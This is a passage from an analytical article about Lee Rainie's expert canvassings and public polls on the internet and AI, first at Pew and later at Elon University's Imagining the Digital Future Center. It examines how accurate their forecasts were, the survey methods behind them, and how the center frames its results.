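Their first topic was intelligence. In the 2009–10 canvassing, 81% of 371 longtime participants had agreed that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence, that people would make better choices, and that Nicholas Carr was wrong. Carr, a technology writer, had argued in The Atlantic that searching and skimming online were weakening his ability to concentrate. *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reported that 76% of all 895 respondents agreed.

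Vogels and her coauthors did not say whether the majority had been right. They pointed out that intelligence has no standard definition, and cited a 2019 research review with some support for both sides. Carr told them that later research had strengthened his case, including experiments in which the mere presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. (Attempts to repeat those experiments have since had mixed results.)

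Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had written a reply to Carr in The Atlantic, was more self-critical. He told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, which he now considered the main story of the 2010s. He said that he and others had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind but had equated the mind with intelligence. Whether or not Google was making people stupid, he said, the internet certainly seemed to be making them angry.

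Larry Press, a professor at California State University, Dominguez Hills, did foresee this in the original canvassing. He wrote that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. Anderson and Rainie printed his answer in 2010, but they had asked about intelligence, so nobody knows how many other respondents shared his view. A canvassing can turn up a good forecast about something its organizers didn't think to ask about, but readers have to find it among hundreds of others before they can know it is good.

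The look-back is weaker evidence of the series' accuracy than it appears, because its three authors chose the eight topics and two of them were judging their own work. They do not seem to have picked only flattering cases, since their summary leaves out one of the clearest successes. In 2007–08, according to Pew Research Center, 77% of respondents expected mobile devices to be the main way most people in the world connected to the internet by 2020. The summary instead uses an earlier statement, backed by 56%, that mobile connections would be available to anyone anywhere at extremely low cost, though roughly 40% of the world's people were still offline in 2020.

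Answers on other topics could hardly count for or against the experts, because a group that splits almost evenly has not made a forecast. In 2011, for example, 51% expected technology firms to protect users from government interference by 2020. A proper test would take every statement from a canvassing, decide in advance what would make each one true, and have outsiders judge the results.

The 2004 canvassing, which asked about the years to 2014, shows that such a test might give mixed results. Two-thirds of respondents predicted at least one devastating attack on the network or the American power grid within ten years, according to Elon University's *The future of the Internet* (2005). No attack had caused that kind of damage by 2014, though this depends on what counts as "devastating". Fifty-nine percent expected more government and business surveillance as computers spread into appliances,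 cars and clothing. Surveillance did grow, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed in 2013, but governments did most of it through phone and internet companies. Only 32% agreed that online voting would be secure and widespread by 2014, which it was not.

### What the percentages are worth

People who spend an hour answering questions about the future of technology may differ in ways nobody can measure from those who delete the emailed invitation. In 2010, Rainie and Anderson wrote that the results could not be projected to any population beyond the respondents, and that they were mainly interested in respondents' observations rather than their choices between statements. They warned respondents that they would struggle with the choices, hoping this would make them write more. On one question about the free flow of information, many who picked the optimistic option explained that it was a hope and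 not necessarily what they expected.

This is a convincing defense of the written answers, since Press's remark about emotion was good however many people agreed with him. It is a less convincing defense of the percentages, which Pew kept putting near the top of its reports. A title such as "Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted" also suggests a finding about experts in general, whatever caveats appear in the methods section. Pew did become more careful in describing its method. It called the early rounds surveys, but by 2014 it was using the term "canvassing" and explaining that it had not drawn a representative, random sample.

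Readers who wanted ideas rather than numbers seem to have been satisfied. *New Pew Canvassing Report*, a notice from the Coalition for Networked Information about the June 2023 results, called these collections "lengthy, very diverse, fascinating and thought-provoking". The coalition was not entirely detached, since its director, Clifford Lynch, had taken part.

Over the years, fewer people replied. For the canvassing that included the jobs question, Smith, Anderson and Rainie invited more than 12,000 people, and 2,551 answered at least one question, about one in five. For the June 2023 report, Rainie and Anderson invited more than 10,000 people and got 305 replies, about 3%. Some of those replies may have come from people who received the link from a friend. The 42% who felt equally excited and concerned were at most about 128 people.

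## Directing the Elon center: surveys and expert views on AI since 2023

Rainie expected to retire when he left Pew. Then Elon's president called and asked whether he wanted to go on working with Anderson, as he told the futurist Tracey Follows in her podcast *The Future of You* in 2026. He had known the university since his daughter was a student there around 2000. He had just come from U.S. News, which was famous for ranking colleges, and he says people on campus treated him "as royalty" in the hope that Elon would move up. (It did, he adds, but not because of him.)

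Rainie started in mid-2023, but Elon unveiled its renamed and enlarged center on February 29, 2024, which is probably why some biographies, such as Enterprise AI World's *Connect with Lee Rainie*, say he took the job in early 2024. The university funds and runs the Imagining the Digital Future Center (the Elon center), and Pew no longer takes part in the canvassings. The main change in method is the addition of national polls, often on the same topics the center puts to experts.

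In October 2026 Rainie also became a senior fellow at Northeastern University's Burnes Center for Social Change. Elon University reported that he had joined the Burnes Center's InnovateUS research team, which studies how public servants use AI.

### Experts and the public, side by side

The center's first study combined a public survey with a canvassing of experts on how AI would affect people's lives by 2040. In October 2023, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,021 American adults from a panel it recruits at random. Over roughly the same weeks, 328 experts answered at least some of the canvassing questions (Rainie and Anderson, 2024, *Research methodologies*).

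Most of the experts (79%) and most of the public (66%) expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy. The two groups differed most about health care, where 78% of the experts but only 36% of the public expected more good than harm. The center also asked the experts about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They split almost evenly on whether it could one day threaten humanity's existence, with 48% calling this likely and 46% unlikely.

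Comparing the two groups takes some care because about a fifth of the public usually answered "not sure," an answer that does not appear in the experts' results on the same topics. On personal relationships, 46% of the public and 47% of the experts expected more harm than good, but the public figure was 59% among those who gave an opinion.

In 2025 the center asked how AI would affect 12 human traits, including empathy, creativity and the capacity to think deeply. About 300 experts answered early that year for a report published in April, *Being Human in 2035*. They were pessimistic about nine traits but more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. In July the polling firm SSRS asked 1,005 adults about the same traits, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to the center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025). The public expected more harm than good to all 12.

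Rainie released the poll at a conference that September. According to the center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025), he said he was surprised that people with more education were more worried, since college graduates are usually keener on new technology. The poll did not cover their reasons, but he guessed that they feared for white-collar jobs or, more broadly, for the well-being of society.

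### Voters, professors and companions

In May 2024, the center and the Elon University Poll reported that most Americans expected abuses of AI to affect that year's election. A survey the center published in March 2025 found that 52% of adults used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Half of those users thought the models were smarter than themselves.

The center also conducted two surveys on higher education with the American Association of Colleges and Universities. The first, in late 2024, drew responses from 337 presidents, provosts, deans and other campus leaders, and the second, a year later, from 1,057 faculty members. The university's headline for the faculty results called the second a "national survey" and said 95% of college faculty feared students would rely too much on AI. But the center's *The AI Challenge* (2026) calls the survey "non-scientific"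 and warns that its results are "not generalizable" to all faculty. Professors with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

The companions survey, published in September 2026, has a different problem, which is that its definition is broad. The center and the Elon University Poll defined "AI companion users" as people who use language models for social, emotional and personal purposes, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Rise of AI Companions*. They made up 27% of adults who use the internet. These uses include confiding in a bot, but also asking for advice on important decisions and rehearsing conversations they expect to have with other people. A third of these users consider their bot a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on the rise of AI companions* (2026). That smaller group, about 9% of adults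 online, is closer to what most readers would understand by companion users.

### The resilience report

In its largest recent canvassing, the center asked experts how people could cope as AI takes on a bigger role. The Center Square, a news service, reported that the organizers invited more than 4,000 experts and that 386 answered at least one question between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Anderson and Rainie (2026) published the results in April as *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*.

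In the center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. 45% thought people would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all in the face of this more advanced AI, and 56% expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Influencing a decision is very different from controlling it. A navigation app, for example, influences most of its users' trips, but drivers can ignore it. The 56% may therefore include both experts who expect AI to advise people on most decisions and experts who expect it to make them.

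The experts' essays fill most of the 378 pages. Rainie told Follows he had not expected so many experts to say that individual grit would no longer be enough. They argued that AI systems increasingly affect people's rights and the information they see, and that only institutions have the expertise and legal force to push back. Many also wanted more "friction", meaning deliberate pauses that make people think before they accept a machine's answer.

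Rainie said that he and Anderson had used AI for a first sorting of the essays into themes, which they then reworked, and that "AI made it better". In a canvassing, sorting by common themes this way risks missing an unusual answer like Larry Press's 2010 remark that the internet would change emotions more than intelligence. About a quarter of the respondents said AI had helped them write their answers.

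### Human Purpose in Peril

The center then polled the public on some of the same worries, surveying 1,505 adults, including 1,163 users of large language models, from May 14 to 18, 2026. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) reported that 69% of respondents said AI would weaken bonds between people a lot (33%) or somewhat (36%).

When respondents had to choose between two statements, 64% chose the one saying that AI would undermine our sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% chose the one saying that AI would help us find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks".

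Chance can't explain a gap of 28 points in a sample this large, but the format may explain some of it. The two shares add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as expecting both effects, expecting neither, or having no idea. The statements also start from different assumptions. Someone who thinks AI will take over only routine tasks may reject the first statement because of its opening words, whatever they think about purpose.

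Another question in the same poll suggests how much the forced choice matters. When asked how confident they were that people would keep their sense of motivation and purpose as AI advances, 46% said they were not confident and 15% said they were, leaving nearly four in ten somewhere in between. The questions differ in more than format, but the pessimists are a majority only when respondents have to pick a side. A forced choice is useful for finding out which way undecided people lean, and here they seem to lean toward worry, but it is a poor measure of how many people hold a firm view.

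Neither survey question fully supports the center's summary. According to the web page for *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), nearly two-thirds of adults said AI was likely to "seriously diminish" people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. But the 64% chose a statement about purpose alone, and it did not include the word "seriously". The closest figure on thinking is the 55% who were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically.

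### Worried, but better off

The users in the poll were much more positive about AI's effects on themselves. 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking, and 8% said it had made it worse. More also reported gains than losses in creativity (45% to 8%), decision-making (39% to 6%) and even social skills (18% to 9%). Half reported no change in their critical thinking, so Rainie and Anderson's statement that users "overwhelmingly reported improvement" is true only of those who reported a change.

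The two views are consistent. The users were describing the chatbots they have now, while the questions about bonds and purpose were about the future. People may also gain individually from something that hurts them as a group. An accountant who works faster with a chatbot is better off, at least until every accountant has one and the firm needs fewer accountants.

The users may also be wrong about themselves. People tend to believe that media affect others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Someone whose critical thinking had gotten worse would also have trouble noticing it. In the same poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers, and 51% said they felt lazy or took shortcuts at least some of the time. We would learn more by testing people's reasoning before and after months of use than by asking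 them about it.

Recent users of AI are nearly as pessimistic about its effect on jobs as adults overall. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age*, which the center published in October 2026, found that 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, as did 80% of those who had used a language model in the previous week. In the same survey, 68% of adults expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent lifestyle, and 65% agreed that people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful. Yet two-thirds of workers were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training.

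The answers were milder when people could say that AI would both help and harm. When asked whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish in five years, 34% of adults said harder and 26% said easier. Among recent users, 30% said harder, 30% said easier, and 33% expected both effects equally.

### What other pollsters found

Other polls from 2026 had similar results. In June, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one.

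The size of the negative share depends heavily on the choices offered. A majority told Ipsos that AI's effect on society today was mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive, according to *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when that option is offered. The Elon center's 64% and Ipsos's 35% therefore do not necessarily conflict.

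Poll findings on jobs are much more consistent. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade and only 6% expected an increase, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. That is close to the Elon center's 83%, so question wording probably explains little of the center's result.

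The trend is less clear. Bentley and Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, and Gallup (2026) reported that views had worsened most among young adults. Pew's share of concerned adults has barely moved since 2023. Young adults are also an exception to the pattern of people worrying about AI's effect on society but not on themselves. McClain (2026) reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to be bad both for society and for them personally.

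### What Rainie himself thinks

In interviews, Rainie moves quickly between his own opinions and his respondents', so the two can be hard to tell apart. His views on privacy have been fairly consistent. At the center's launch he said that AI would make it easier to work out what people like and "how we can be moved in a certain direction", according to Elon University's *The Future of AI*. By 2026 he had a more specific worry. He told Follows that social media companies designed their products to hold people's attention, while AI is also "optimized for intimacy". An AI agent that acts for someone needs to know a great deal about them, and people disclose more to whatever they trust.

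His remarks on regulation are more general and mostly concern accountability. If the people who build a system can't say who is responsible when it goes wrong, he said, "maybe these systems shouldn't be given the kind of power" they have. He was partly summarizing the experts, but he presented this as the argument people ought to make. He also thinks a backlash is forming, as one did against social media around 2014, and that critics are better organized this time. Public opinion in the polls fits his view, but behavior does not yet, since 65% of adults in the center's May poll had used a language model in the past week.

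He also has hopes for AI. He told Follows that it lets curious people go down "the deepest rabbit hole", and he expects "a flowering" where it saves time or gives ordinary people access to professional expertise. On work, he is less interested in the number of jobs than in how people will find a sense of identity and purpose once AI disrupts the jobs they have.

In a newspaper column, *In the age of AIs, what are humans good for?*, Rainie listed the human traits he considered "unique (so far)", including imagination, moral reasoning, judgment, curiosity, empathy and consciousness. He was wise to add "so far", because in his September 2025 talk he said that computers increasingly mimic people's emotional, social and moral intelligence, which covers several items on the list. Imitating empathy may not be the same as having it, but the difference might matter little to an employer, or to someone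 who already thinks of a chatbot as a friend.

Rainie seems to worry more about people giving up than about machines pushing them aside. "We could become obsolete by our own will," he said in the podcast episode *Lee Rainie on being human in 2035* (2025), though he added that people want to feel their lives matter.

### A "mini manifesto"

At Pew, Rainie could not take a position on how the world ought to be. He told Follows that the Elon center is "not driven by an agenda" either. But later in the interview he said that the resilience report was "treated as a mini manifesto", and that the time had seemed right for the center to suggest solutions as well as diagnose problems. He credited the topic largely to Follows, whose answer to the 2025 canvassing had made him want to ask about solutions.

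The argument that he no longer follows Pew's rule is based mostly on his own statements. When the center released the work survey in October, he said that employers, institutions and others serving the public now faced the "immediate challenge" of building an infrastructure to support human resilience. The survey does not establish that. Sixty percent of adults agreed that workers must adapt by themselves rather than expect outside help, although 59% also thought the wealth AI generates should be widely shared. His 2025 conference slides, *Being human in the age of AI*, list six principles for higher education, including that "people, not technology, must be at the center of our work".

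In the center's defense, its April news release, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), attributes the call for "radical change" to the experts. Pew also published experts' hopes when Rainie worked there. The center calls itself non-partisan, and a general appeal for stronger institutions is not an endorsement of any bill or party. Pew's rule applied only to Pew. University researchers often recommend policies, and readers can allow for an opinion more easily when the researcher states it.

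Still, Rainie could not have made the October statement at Pew. He could have reported that experts wanted a resilience infrastructure, but not called for one himself. The departure is mild, since few people oppose resilience. It matters more for how the center presents its data. The center sides with the 64% in the title *Human Purpose in Peril*, and readers have to look at the questions to learn what the other 36% chose or what the options were.
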